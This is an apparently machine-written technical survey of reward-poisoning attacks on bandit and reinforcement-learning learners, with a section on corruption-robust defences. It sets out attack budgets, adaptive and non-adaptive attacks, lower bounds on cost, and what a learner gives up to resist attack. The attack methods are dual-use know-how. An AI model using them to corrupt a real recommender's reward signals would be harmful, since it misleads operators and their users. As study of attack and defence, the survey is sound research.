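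Jun and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials of 100,000 rounds each, with a rate of 1/t. The cost grew in proportion to the logarithm of time and rose faster when the better action had a larger lead. More noise also raised the cost, but its relative effect shrank in longer runs, as the theory predicts.

Against UCB, an attacker can reduce the number of tries by making deeper cuts. If it keeps each competing action's average at least a distance d below the target's, Jun and colleagues prove that UCB tries that action at most

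2 + 9σ² · log T/d²

times, with high probability. For ten million rounds, σ = 0.1 and a competing action that leads by 0.1, the limit is 147 tries at d = 0.1 but only three at d = 1. The main part of the cost bound, which leaves out a term for noise, falls from 29 to 3.8. At d = 4 it rises again to 8.6, because UCB tries the action about twice however deep the cut is.

A simulated UCB learner took the target action in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. The attacker spent most of its total on a few large reward cuts near the beginning.

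Deep cuts can't lower the total attack cost in the same way against ε-greedy, because its random tries don't depend on an action's past rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* suggests, for a related reason, that UCB may be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit, and contrasts it with randomised algorithms such as ε-greedy. That contrast holds if the ε-greedy learner keeps exploring enough, but with an exploration rate of 1/t, the attacker needed only about six cuts against the learner in the earlier example.

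In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) studied attacks on algorithms that Jun and colleagues had left open, such as Thompson sampling, which chooses actions by drawing random guesses about their average rewards. They also studied learners that update only periodically, so an attacker can alter a batch of collected rewards before the next update.

### Attacking an unknown environment

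A bandit attacker can estimate the averages it needs by watching the true rewards. With several states, the smallest cut in reward that works also depends on where each action leads, and estimating all the transitions could take a long time. Rangi and colleagues avoid this by making the cuts deep enough to work whatever the transitions are.

Their learner plays T episodes of H steps each. The attacker doesn't know the average rewards, the transitions or the learner's algorithm. It does know that every average lies between −M and M, and it knows the size of the noise, σ. For each state and action, it keeps a confidence interval, a range that contains the true average with high probability. The interval starts as the full range from −M to M and later has a half-width of about

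σ · √(4 · log(2THSA)/(N + 1)),

where N is the number of times the attacker has seen that pair, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

The attacker leaves the rewards of target actions alone. When the learner takes a non-target action at step h, the attacker replaces the reward with

(lower limit for the target action) − m − (H − h) · (highest upper limit − lowest lower limit).

The last two limits cover all states and actions. After step h, H − h steps remain. In the attacker's worst case, the deviation leads to states where the target policy earns the highest possible reward at every remaining step, while following the target would have earned the lowest. The penalty in the last term covers this difference, so the deviation is still worse by at least m.

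The two-state example shows how much this caution adds to the attack cost. The target policy is to stay in each state, episodes have two steps, and the true reward for switching is 1. Suppose the attacker has learned all the averages exactly and uses m = 0.1.

| Step | State | Reported reward for switching, transitions known | Reported reward for switching, transitions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
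| 1 | s1 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | s2 | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| 2 | s1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | s2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At the last step, transitions don't matter and the two attacks are the same. In s2 at the first step, an attacker who knows the transitions can avoid most of the penalty for switching, because switching already leads to a poor state. The difference between the attacks grows with the length of the episode. With ten steps, an attacker who knows the transitions reports a reward of −3.0 for switching in s1 at the first step, and one who doesn't reports −6.6.

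Uncertainty about the averages makes the cuts even larger. A successful attack keeps the learner away from most non-target actions, so the attacker sees few rewards from those actions and their confidence intervals stay wide. The penalty uses the highest upper confidence limit of any action, so one rarely tried action can keep it large throughout the run.

For a learner whose regret is of order √T, Rangi and colleagues obtain a total attack cost of the same order, ignoring logarithms and powers of H. The attacker alters at most about √T/m rewards, and its ignorance raises the total cost by a factor of only about √(log T).

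That factor can make a large difference to the guaranteed cost. In the two-state example with a million episodes, σ = 0.5 and M = 1, the bound in the proof allows a single reward to be changed by about 57, compared with 3.1 in the white-box attack. With a regret of 1,000 and m = 0.1, both attacks alter at most 10,000 rewards, but the guaranteed limits on cost are about 570,000 and 31,000. Actual costs should be lower, because the proof assumes the worst case at several points.

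The proof also relies on a regret bound for a learner that isn't under attack. Such bounds normally assume that average rewards stay fixed, but this attacker changes its false rewards as its estimates improve. The proof doesn't rule out a learner that meets the bound in every fixed environment but does worse when the rewards drift.

An attacker who knows M can avoid the problem by estimating nothing and reporting a reward of −(2H − 1)M − m for every non-target action throughout the run. This value is low enough at every step because the target policy always earns between −M and M per step. The false environment is then fixed, so the regret argument applies directly as long as the learner's guarantee covers rewards this low.

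In the two-state example, the fixed report is −3.1, which changes a reward by at most 4.1 apart from noise. The total cost is again of order √T, without the extra logarithmic factor. Estimating the averages is therefore worthwhile mainly when M is a poor guess, for instance when rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the attacker knows only that they lie between −100 and 100.

### Attacking many learners in turn

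An attacker may also face many learners that train in the same environment one after another, such as virtual assistants that each adapt to their own user. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack called U2 for L such learners that each train for T steps. The attacker starts without knowing the rewards, the transitions or the learners' algorithms. It uses the first learners to explore the environment, then uses what it has learned to attack the rest.

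During the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, which makes all policies equally good. But the learner's data can't rule out that a rarely tried action is slightly better than the others, so a learner that reliably finds near-optimal policies has to keep trying every action.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove this by comparing the coin-flip environment with two others, one where a particular action gives slightly more reward and is part of every near-optimal policy, and one where it gives slightly less and is part of none. A learner that rarely tries the action will probably see the same rewards in both environments and choose the same policy, so it must often be wrong in at least one of them. An efficient learner can't be wrong that often, so it has to try the action frequently.

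The attacker records the true rewards and transitions as these learners explore. After each learner, it works out which environments are still plausible. It stops exploring once it finds cuts that work in all of them and exceed the minimum χₘ by at most a chosen amount. It then applies these cuts to every remaining learner's non-target actions.

The original bound is on the average cost per learner and step, and it includes a fixed penalty λ for every off-target step. Multiplying by L · T turns it into a total cost with two parts. At most k₀ learners go to exploration, at a roughly constant cost in each of their T steps. The other learners cost the attacker only when they take suboptimal actions, which happens about √T times per learner for a learner with √T regret. The paper gives k₀ as O(log L), so the total is of order

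T · log L + L · √T,

ignoring other logarithms. This agrees with the rate that Rangi and colleagues derive from the paper.

The rate is slightly misleading for longer runs. The part of k₀ that grows with log L shrinks as each learner gets closer to the best policy, and learners usually get closer when they have more steps. But k₀ also contains the term 8 · log(1/p), which doesn't shrink. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 4p, so for a 96% guarantee (p = 0.01) the bound allows at least 37 learners for exploration, however long each one trains. The bound on exploration cost therefore remains linear in T.

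If the true rewards are clicks, replacing each one with a coin flip changes half of them on average, whatever the click rate. With a million steps per learner, 37 exploratory learners would therefore cost 18.5 million. Even with only 37 exploratory learners, if each later learner costs 3,015, as in the first example, the attacker would need more than 6,000 learners in total to bring the average exploration cost per learner down to 3,015.

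Rangi and colleagues point out that their attack could be run on each learner separately at a total cost of order L√T, which removes the T · log L term. It also works on a single learner, whereas U2 needs some learners to explore with and others to attack.

However, Rangi and colleagues' attacker needs to know M in advance, while U2 estimates the range of rewards from its observations. U2 also learns the transitions, so it can bring its cuts close to the minimum, while the other attacker has to keep making larger cuts because it doesn't know them. With enough learners, U2 could therefore change rewards by less in total in practice, despite its worse rate.

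An attacker could avoid U2's exploration cost if it already had enough records of the environment, for example from watching earlier learners without interfering. Rakhsha and colleagues give a separate bound for this case, which exceeds the white-box bound by an amount that depends on how often the records contain the rarest state-action pair. Ordinary learners may provide few records of actions they quickly abandon, so the attacker might have to watch many learners before its estimates were good enough.

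## How does the learner's exploration change the attack's speed and cost?

An attacker can change a reward only after the learner has visited the state and taken the action that earns it, so the attack is slower if the learner rarely does so. Continued exploration also adds to the attack's cost, because the learner keeps trying non-target actions and earning rewards that the attacker has to correct.

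### Covering time

The covering time L is the number of rounds a learner needs, from any starting point, to take every action in every state at least once. For an ε-greedy learner, L can grow exponentially with the number of states.

In Zhang and colleagues' calculation for the five-cell corridor, each episode starts in the fourth cell, next to the goal, and the learner already prefers to go right. With ε = 0.1, it goes left with probability 0.05, so it needs 20 rounds on average to get from the fourth cell to the third. The next move to the left takes longer because the learner usually returns to the fourth cell first. If a move to the left takes d rounds on average, the next takes 20 + 19d.

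| Move | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| fourth cell to third | 20 |
| third cell to second | 400 |
| second cell to left-most | 7,620 |

The learner therefore needs about 8,040 rounds to reach the left-most cell, and each further cell multiplies the time by about 19, so a 12-cell corridor would take about 7 trillion rounds. (The closed formula in the paper's appendix gives 442 rounds for five cells and doesn't satisfy the equations above it, but it has the same growth rate.) Exploring less makes the wait much longer, and at ε = 0.01 the learner needs about 8 million rounds to cross the five-cell corridor.

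This problem is specific to environments with several states. In a bandit, ε-greedy exploration is only inefficient, with regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with a "combination lock", an environment where the same strategy has regret exponential in episode length.

### Do attacks that ignore the learner's progress have to be slow?

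A non-adaptive attack chooses δ from the current state, action and next state only. An adaptive attack also reads the learner's Q-table. Zhang and colleagues prove that their non-adaptive attack, the one that works whenever Δ exceeds Δ₃, has an expected number of off-target rounds J of order L⁵ at most. The proof has three steps:

1. The false rewards are fixed, so Q-learning converges to a known table. If the learning rate in round t is 1/(1 + t)^ω, an earlier result gives the time to get close to that table as roughly L^(3 + 1/ω) + L^(1/(1 − ω)).
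2. Taking ω close to ½ turns the larger term into L⁵. The probability that the table is still too far away after t rounds is then at most a constant times exp(−√(t/L⁵)).
3. Adding up these probabilities over all rounds gives a constant times 2L⁵.

Zhang and colleagues chose ω for simplicity, and a value near 0.77 would lower the exponent to about 4.3. Either way, the bound is far too high to be a useful prediction on the corridor. L is at least 8,040 there, which makes L⁵ over 10¹⁹, while the attack's measured J was about 9,430.

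The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't prove the abstract's claim that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps". It gives an upper bound for one particular attack, which cannot show that the attack is slow, and calculates the covering time on the corridor. That calculation assumes that the learner already prefers to go right, but a different set of fixed rewards might bring it to the left-most cell before it forms that preference.

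*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes another combination lock. Every reward is zero until the learner has chosen the correct action at each of H/2 steps in a row. Its Q-table starts at zero and stays there until the first success, so it can only guess. With A actions, this takes on the order of A^(H/2) episodes, or about a million when A = 2 and H/2 = 20.

An attacker using fixed rewards can quickly get the learner to open this lock by adding a small bonus to the reward for the correct action at each step. A learner that always takes the highest-valued action and breaks ties at random makes, on average, one wrong choice per step before it finds the bonus, and it opens the lock after about 20 failed episodes. The corridor is harder because the target policy leads the learner away from the cell where the attacker still has something to teach it.

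Fixed penalties can also speed up exploration. Koenig and Simmons prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that Q-learning's search for a goal becomes tractable if every action carries a penalty. If the Q-table starts at zero, a penalty lowers the value of the action just tried below the values of the untried ones, so the learner tries a different action when it returns to that state. A non-adaptive attacker can impose such penalties, although it must also make the target policy best in the end. It therefore remains open whether every non-adaptive attack on the corridor takes exponential time.

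### Steering the learner to distant states

Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack first trains the learner to reach distant states, instead of relying on the learner's own exploration to get there.

In the attack's basic step, the attacker chooses an action for the learner's current state and adjusts the reward until the Q-table ranks that action first. If the learner took the chosen action, the attacker adds just enough reward to rank it first. If the learner took a different action, the attacker subtracts just enough to rank that action below the chosen one. This takes at most |A|/(1 − ε) visits to the state in expectation, where |A| is the number of actions.

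The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the target states, meaning the states where it has a preference, from the farthest from the start to the nearest.
2. It teaches the learner the quickest route to the farthest target state, even where that route contradicts the target policy.
3. When the learner arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action there.
4. It moves on to the next target state and teaches a new route, without disturbing the target actions already in place.

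In the corridor, the attacker first makes the learner prefer going left everywhere. Once the learner walks into the wall at the left-most cell, the attacker restores the preference for going right in the second cell, then the third, then the fourth. In the opposite order the attack would get stuck, because a learner that already goes right in the second cell reaches the left-most cell only through random moves, and never when ε = 0.

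### The bound on the fast attack

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if Δ is large enough,

J ≤ k · |S| · |A| · H/(1 − ε) + (|A|/(1 − ε)) · (|A|/ε)^k · Dε.

Here k is the number of target states, |S| the number of states, H the maximum length of an episode and ε the exploration rate. The ε-diameter, Dε, is the longest average travel time from any state to any other when the learner follows the best policy for that journey but still makes random choices at rate ε.

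The first term covers teaching the routes. For each target state, the learner may spend up to |S||A|/(1 − ε) episodes running into states where it hasn't learned the route yet, and each episode can last H rounds.

The second term covers travel to the target states and the visits needed to teach them. To reach the next target state, the learner may have to pass through one where it has already been taught the target action, and that action may lead the wrong way. The learner then gets past that state only by randomly choosing the right action, which has probability ε/|A|. Each such state can therefore multiply the travel time by |A|/ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the factor is 20 per target state, or 20^k for k target states.

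For an environment with 100 states, two actions, H = 100, ε = 0.1 and Dε = 50, the bound grows as follows.

| Target states k | Teaching routes | Travel and target actions | Bound on J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,222 | 2,222 | 24,444 |
| 2 | 44,444 | 44,444 | 88,889 |
| 3 | 66,667 | 888,889 | 955,556 |
| 5 | 111,111 | 356 million | 356 million |

The bound is therefore polynomial in the number of states only if k stays near log |S|. If k equals the natural logarithm of |S|, then 20^k is about |S|³, but if k is a fixed share of all states, the bound is exponential again. Dε must also be polynomial. Zhang and colleagues show that it is for grid worlds, where even a learner moving at random reaches any cell in order |S|² rounds on average.

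### Does an adaptive attacker benefit from exploration?

The factor |A|/ε grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so under the bound an attack on a learner that hardly explores can take arbitrarily long. The actual attack need not meet the obstacle behind this factor. The proof allows the attacker to visit the target states in any order, but the attack starts with the farthest, and a farther state doesn't lie on the shortest route to a nearer one.

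A follow-up by four of the same researchers gives a sharper answer. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, study a teacher who can see the Q-table and set rewards of any size, but can't alter transitions. Mathematically this teacher is the same as an adaptive attacker without a limit on Δ. Let d be the number of steps on the shortest path to the hardest-to-reach state, and p the smallest non-zero transition probability. In the worst environment, the best possible teacher needs a number of rounds of order

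|S| · |A| · H · (1/(p(1 − ε)))^d,

with a slightly smaller lower bound in which |S| − d replaces |S|.

The lower bound comes from an environment called the peacock. A chain of d states, the neck, leads to a fan of tail states where the teacher has to change the learner's preferences. A wrong action in the neck sends the learner to a dead end for the rest of the episode. This can happen even after the teacher has made the learner prefer the right action in every neck state, because the learner still explores. In this paper, ε is the probability of choosing an action other than the preferred one, so if transitions are reliable, the learner gets through the neck with probability (1 − ε)^d. With a neck of 20 states, it needs on average about eight trips per success at ε = 0.1, about a million at ε = 0.5 and only one at ε = 0.

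The effect of exploration on speed thus depends on whether the attacker can see the Q-table. A non-adaptive attacker often relies on random moves to bring the learner to distant states. An adaptive attacker can lead the learner there, and random moves then slow the attack. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* also shows that adaptive attacks are not always fast. In the peacock, even the best adaptive attack takes exponential time in d whenever ε is above zero. This is consistent with the earlier bound, because Dε is also exponential in d there.

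### The larger per-step bound

The fast attack must be allowed to make large changes to the reward. Zhang and colleagues define Δ₄ as the limit above which the attack never has to reduce a planned change. They give no formula for Δ₄, but in simulations on the five-cell corridor they found it to be 1, compared with 0.132 for Δ₃.

Δ₄ is large partly because the attacker wants to reverse a preference in one update, and a single update moves an estimate only a fraction α of the way toward its new target. To close a gap of 0.1385 at the left-most cell in one step, the attacker has to add about 0.15 to the reward if α is 0.9, but about 14 if α is 0.01. The experiments use an α of 0.9, which favours this attack. The attacker would need a much larger Δ or many more visits if the learner's learning rate had already shrunk.

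### Attack speed on corridors and grids

On the five-cell corridor, the non-adaptive attack had 9,430 off-target rounds at Δ = 0.2, close to the 8,040 rounds an average learner needs to reach the left-most cell by chance. The fast adaptive attack needed 30.4 rounds at Δ = 1, and 13 after TD3 refined it.

The first two figures come from different values of Δ, but in the runs at equal values, an attacker was fast only with both the Q-table and a large Δ.

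The fast attack needed about 30 rounds, far fewer than the theory guarantees. If all four cells other than the goal count as target states, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the attack implies, (|A|/ε)^k is 160,000 and the bound on J exceeds 350,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested how an attack's speed depends on the corridor's size by running attacks on corridors of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with Δ = 2, and averaging over 1,000 runs. For the best non-adaptive attack TD3 found, J followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which suggests exponential growth. For both adaptive attacks, J grew linearly, even though the bound is exponential in the number of target states, which grew with the corridor.

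The evidence for exponential growth is weaker than it looks in the plot, because it comes from only five corridor sizes and from attacks found by TD3, which may not be optimal. If these runs lasted 100,000 rounds, as the paper's other corridor runs did, J could not exceed 100,000 and would have grown less than fourfold per added state, compared with the factor of 19 from the covering-time calculation. One possible reason for the slower growth is that fixed rewards with a large Δ can themselves make the learner explore.

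On a 10-by-10 grid, the order of the target states mattered. In one test, the farthest target cell came first in a chain of target actions, so a learner that started there passed through all the others, and TD3 could hardly improve on the hand-built attack. In another test, the farthest cell was in the middle of the chain, and the hand-built attack took about 1,000 rounds, while TD3's refinement of it took about 500. When TD3 did not start from the hand-built attack, it never installed all the target actions, either on the grid or on corridors of 6 and 12 states. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TD3 also had trouble exploring, since it rarely came across the distant target states while learning to attack.

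### The running cost of constant exploration

A fast attack can still have a high total cost. If the exploration rate ε never falls, the learner keeps taking non-target actions forever, and the attacker has to keep altering the rewards for those actions. If the attacker stopped, the learner's estimates would drift back toward the true values, and the target action would eventually no longer have the highest estimate.

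In the one-state environment with rewards of 1 and 0.4, the attacker has to cut the better action's reward by 0.6 to produce a tie. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner takes that action at random in 5% of rounds. The attack costs 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 per round, or 30,000 over a million rounds. With more states, the cost per round of a non-target-only attack is about

(ε/|A|) · (sum over states s of μ(s) · sum over actions a of χₘ(s, a)),

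where μ(s) is now the share of time that the exploring learner spends in s. On the news site, where the attacker wants gossip for fresh visitors and in-depth reports for tired ones, half the visitors are fresh and the only cut is 0.09. The cost is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.00225 per visitor.

Rakhsha and colleagues derive a similar limit on the number of off-target actions. Suppose the learner's Q-table is accurate enough from round N onward. Up to then every action may be off target, and afterwards only random ones are, so with high probability the expected number over T rounds is at most

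N + ε · (T − N).

For N = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is 109,000. The second part grows linearly with T, so the attack's total cost also grows with T. The regret-to-cost bound for no-regret learners has no such linear term.

In their experiment with Q-learning and UCRL, Rakhsha and colleagues ran the four-state chain for 100,000 rounds and let the attacker alter both rewards and transitions, but only for non-target actions. The average cost levelled off for Q-learning but kept falling for UCRL, which they attribute to Q-learning's constant exploration rate.

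That explanation fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The Q-learner discounted future rewards and UCRL didn't, and the two algorithms learn in different ways. A run of Q-learning with a falling exploration rate would have been a cleaner comparison. UCRL also did better than its guarantee. With probability 1 − p its regret is at most

34 · D · |S| · √(|A| · T · log(T/p)),

where D is the diameter for a learner that makes no random moves. With four states, two actions and p = 0.05, this limit exceeds T for at least the first 600,000 rounds, six times the length of the run. The falling curves are therefore evidence about UCRL's actual behaviour, which its regret bound couldn't have predicted at this length.

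### Why J can be finite when the total cost is not

J depends only on which actions the learner prefers, and a random action doesn't change those preferences if the attacker corrects the reward that follows. Once the target actions' Q-values are far enough above the others, they can stay highest forever while the attacker keeps altering rewards.

In most of the corridor, the target action is also the best one under the true rewards, so the attacker can leave the rewards unchanged when the learner chooses at random there. At the left-most cell, however, the fast attack also raises the reward for walking into the wall whenever that action is about to stop being the learner's top choice. The attack is designed to minimise J, and it breaks the rule that keeps total cost low, which is to change rewards only for non-target actions.

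If the learner's exploration rate falls over time, the attack no longer has a permanent cost, but a non-adaptive attacker may run out of chances to teach the learner. In the five-cell corridor, a learner that prefers to go right reaches the left-most cell only after about three random moves to the left in quick succession. At exploration rate ε, the probability of this is roughly (ε/2)³ per round. If the rate in round t is 1/t, these probabilities add up to a small finite number, so after the early rounds the learner will probably never see that cell again. A rate of 1/t^(1/3) falls just slowly enough for the visits to continue forever. At that rate, the learner makes about 15,000 random choices in a million rounds, compared with 100,000 at a constant rate of 0.1, and the number of random choices in T rounds grows like T^(2/3).

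## What is the least any attacker must spend, and can a learner raise it?

The attacks described so far show that certain budgets are enough, but not that a smaller budget must fail. Most proofs that smaller budgets fail come from research on defence, where theorists design learners whose regret stays low even when someone corrupts part of their rewards.

### From a robustness guarantee to a minimum cost

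Suppose a learner's regret, measured on the true rewards, is at most f(T, C) over T episodes when the attacker spends C in total. Suppose also that the target policy earns g less per episode than the best policy. A successful attack makes the learner follow the target in all but o(T) episodes, which causes a regret of gT − o(T). The attacker therefore needs a budget C large enough that

f(T, C) ≥ gT − o(T).

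In the two-state example with episodes that start in s1, the target policy earns 0.5 and the best policy earns 2, so g is 1.5. Over a million episodes, a successful attack causes regret of about 1.5 million. If the learner guarantees regret of at most √T + C², ignoring constants, the attacker must spend at least about 1,220. If it guarantees at most √T + C, the attacker must spend at least about 1.5 million. The minimum grows like √T under the first guarantee and like T under the second.

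The argument requires g to be a fixed positive number. If the target differs from the best policy only in states that the learner never reaches, following the target loses no reward, so the guarantee does not imply a minimum cost.

### The √T bound for episodic learners

Rangi and colleagues base their claim that no attack can improve on the √T order of their combined attack on rewards and actions on this argument. The tamper-resistant learner they rely on has regret of order √T + C², as *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) shows. If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and so does the regret. The learner therefore can't be following a policy that loses a fixed amount in nearly every episode.

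Rangi and colleagues credit the guarantee to BARBAR-RL, but Chen and colleagues prove it for a different algorithm. BARBAR-RL keeps sampling every policy at random, the promising ones more often, so that later data can correct early corruption. Its own guarantee holds only if the attacker commits to its changes before seeing which policy the learner has picked. An attacker who sees the choice first can corrupt only the episodes that use one particular policy.

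For that stronger attacker, Chen and colleagues propose brute-force policy elimination, which permanently discards any policy that trails the best by a large enough margin. They set the margin so that changes totalling up to about √T can't cause the algorithm to discard the best policy. Above that total, the guarantee is no longer useful. The algorithm is impractical because its computing time grows with the number of policies, but a lower bound on attack cost requires only that such a learner exist. The algorithm's regret without an attack is also of order √T, so Rangi and colleagues' conclusion still holds for it.

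One learner with √T regret defeats every attack whose cost grows more slowly than √T, so an attack that has to work against every learner with √T regret must cost at least order √T. Attacks on other learners with equally good regret, such as UCB, may cost much less.

Success must also mean that the learner follows the target policy in nearly all episodes. Rangi and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the number of target actions grows in proportion to T. Even a learner that is not under attack can meet that condition if the best policy and the target policy agree in some state that every episode visits.

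For bandits, *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a similar result. Suppose an attacker must succeed in T − o(T) rounds without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. Then, for some learner with regret of order T^α, the attack cost is at least of order T^α. The proof uses a version of Exp3, a bandit algorithm that picks its actions at random, and a lower bound on how often it tries each action.

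### Why some guarantees seem to rule out √T attacks

Attacks with a cost of √T provably work against learners with √T regret. Several robust learners have regret of order √T + C, which seems to imply that every successful attack must have a cost proportional to T. Both results are correct, because the papers measure C differently or assume the learner is given C in advance.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a regret bound of order √T + C for a learner that isn't told C, in environments with finitely many states and actions. The attacker sets the false rewards for each episode before the learner acts. C is the sum over episodes of the largest change to any state-action pair's reward, even if the learner never takes that action.

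In the one-state environment with rewards of 1 and 0.4, the attacker must lower the better action's reward by 0.7 to install the worse action with a margin of 0.1. If the learner has a regret of 1,000 on the poisoned rewards over a million rounds, it takes the better action 10,000 times.

| What C counts | C | √T + C |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to rewards the learner receives | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Largest change to any action's reward, in every round | 700,000 | 701,000 |

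The learner loses 0.6 in each of the other 990,000 rounds, or 594,000 in total, which is within the 701,000 that Wei and colleagues' guarantee allows. If C counted only the rewards the learner receives, the loss would exceed the limit given by the same formula. The attack is the same in both rows, because the attacker can write down a fixed false table before the first round. But an attacker who pays for each fake click pays the 7,000.

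The attacker's timing also matters when the learner relies on random choices. Wei and colleagues run several learning algorithms side by side, each prepared for a different amount of corruption, and pick one at random in each round. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why such randomness gives less protection against an attacker who sees the action first. Many bandit algorithms divide an observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. If the learner takes an action in 1% of rounds, changing its reward by 1 shifts the learner's estimate by 100. An attacker who sees the action first can make this change only in a round where the learner takes that action, while one who must commit beforehand has to make it in about 100 rounds to get the same effect.

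Other guarantees cover an attacker who waits to see the learner's action, and count only corruption of the rewards the learner receives. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove a regret bound of order d√T + dC, where d is the number of features that describe an action. Their learner gives less weight to rewards from actions it has little data on, because corruption does the most damage there. But it needs C, or an upper limit Ĉ, before it starts.

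If the operator sets the limit to Ĉ, the regret guarantee is d√T + dĈ even without an attack. To make attackers spend an amount proportional to T, the operator would have to set Ĉ proportional to T, which would make this guarantee linear in T. The theorems about √T attacks assume a learner with √T regret, so they don't cover a learner with this setting.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extend the method to environments with many states, where the learner approximates values with a general class of functions. They also get √T + C when the learner knows C.

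*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) presents an earlier robust learner for episodic environments, with another definition of C. According to Chen and colleagues, C there is the number of corrupted episodes, however small the changes, and the worst-case regret is of order C√T + C². An attacker therefore has to corrupt on the order of √T episodes.

The next table leaves out constants and the size of the environment. The BARBAR-RL entry assumes the attacker changes only rewards and leaves transitions intact, so the squared terms in its regret guarantee vanish.

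| Learner | Attacker commits | What C counts | Knows C? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARBAR-RL, Chen and colleagues | before the action | largest change to any pair | no | √T + C |
| Brute-force elimination, Chen and colleagues | after the action | largest change to any pair | no | √T + C² |
| Wei and colleagues | before the action | largest change to any pair | no | √T + C |
| He and colleagues | after the action | change to the received reward | yes | √T + C |
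| Ye and colleagues | after the action | change to the received value | yes | √T + C |

In the brute-force row, the two ways of counting give the same result for reward poisoning. An attacker who waits for the learner's action changes the reward only for the state-action pair just visited, so the largest change is also the one the learner receives.

Newer work on defending against attackers who wait still often assumes a known limit on the attack. Di and Gu's learner is given C, and the learner in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) is given an upper limit on the number of labels an attacker may flip.

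### What a learner gives up to become expensive to attack

If an attacker sees each action before changing its reward, a learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget C can't both guarantee √T regret without an attack and make linear regret require a budget linear in T. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that if a learner guarantees regret of at most B without an attack, where B ≤ T/16, then an attacker with a budget of 2B can force linear regret in some problem with two actions.

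A pair of bandits shows why:

1. In the first bandit, the actions pay 0.5 and 0.25 on average. The learner loses 0.25 whenever it takes the second action, so it can take that action at most 4B times.
2. In the second bandit, the second action really pays 0.75. The attacker lowers its reward by 0.5 whenever the learner takes it.
3. The learner sees the same averages in both bandits, so in the second one it again takes the better action at most 4B times.
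4. The attacker spends at most 4B × 0.5 = 2B, and the learner loses 0.25 in every other round.

The learner could detect its mistake in the second bandit only by trying the second action more often. That would raise its regret in the first bandit, where nobody is attacking it.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, turn this into a rule for regret guarantees of the form T^α + C^β, with α between ½ and 1. An attack with cost C of about T^α can force linear regret, so C^β must then be at least about T, which requires β to be at least 1/α. For a learner with √T regret, the C^β term must therefore be C² or worse. Chen and colleagues had conjectured that their C² term was unavoidable. Since a bandit is an episodic environment with one state and one step, the rule confirms their conjecture for the exponents of T and C.

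A learner can move along this trade-off by being slower to reject actions. Wang and colleagues analyse one that tries all remaining actions equally often and, after N tries of each, drops any action whose average trails the best average by more than

2 · (√(log(2KT/p)/N) + Ĉ/N).

Here K is the number of actions and p is the permitted chance of failure. The square root accounts for noise. Ĉ/N accounts for an attack, because changes totalling Ĉ can move the average of N rewards by at most Ĉ/N. If the attacker's changes total no more than Ĉ, the learner keeps the best action with probability at least 1 − p.

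Suppose p = 0.05 and a site has a million visitors and two articles, with click rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The attacker erases every click on the better article until the learner drops it. The following figures come from the rule and ignore random fluctuations.

| Limit Ĉ set by the operator | Clicks lost without an attack | Clicks the attacker must erase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 3,600 | 3,400 |
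| 10,000 | 24,200 | 27,500 |

The attacker's cost rises roughly in proportion to the operator's loss. If the learner drops the better article, the site loses up to 100,000 clicks over the run. Raising Ĉ from 0 to 1,000 loses about 2,900 more clicks in a run without an attacker, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a successful attack by at least about three percentage points. With Ĉ above about 22,000, the learner wouldn't drop the worse article within a million visitors, and the site would lose 50,000 clicks even without an attacker.

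For linear contextual bandits, He et al. give a learner that can have regret of order B without an attack and withstand any attack costing up to order B/d. They also prove that no learner can do much better, because an attack costing a sufficiently large multiple of B/d forces linear regret on any learner whose regret without an attack is at most B. With d fixed and constants ignored, a learner that accepts regret of T^(3/4) instead of √T over a million rounds raises both its regret without an attack and the attacker's minimum cost from 1,000 to about 32,000.

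A learner's regret without an attack sets an upper limit on the minimum corruption needed to mislead it. High regret alone doesn't make a learner hard to attack, since a badly designed learner may lose a lot of reward and still be easy to mislead.

Small attacks do little harm even when the learner doesn't know C. According to Bogunovic and colleagues, the best achievable regret stays of order √T as long as C is below about T^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, that limit on C is about 30 units.

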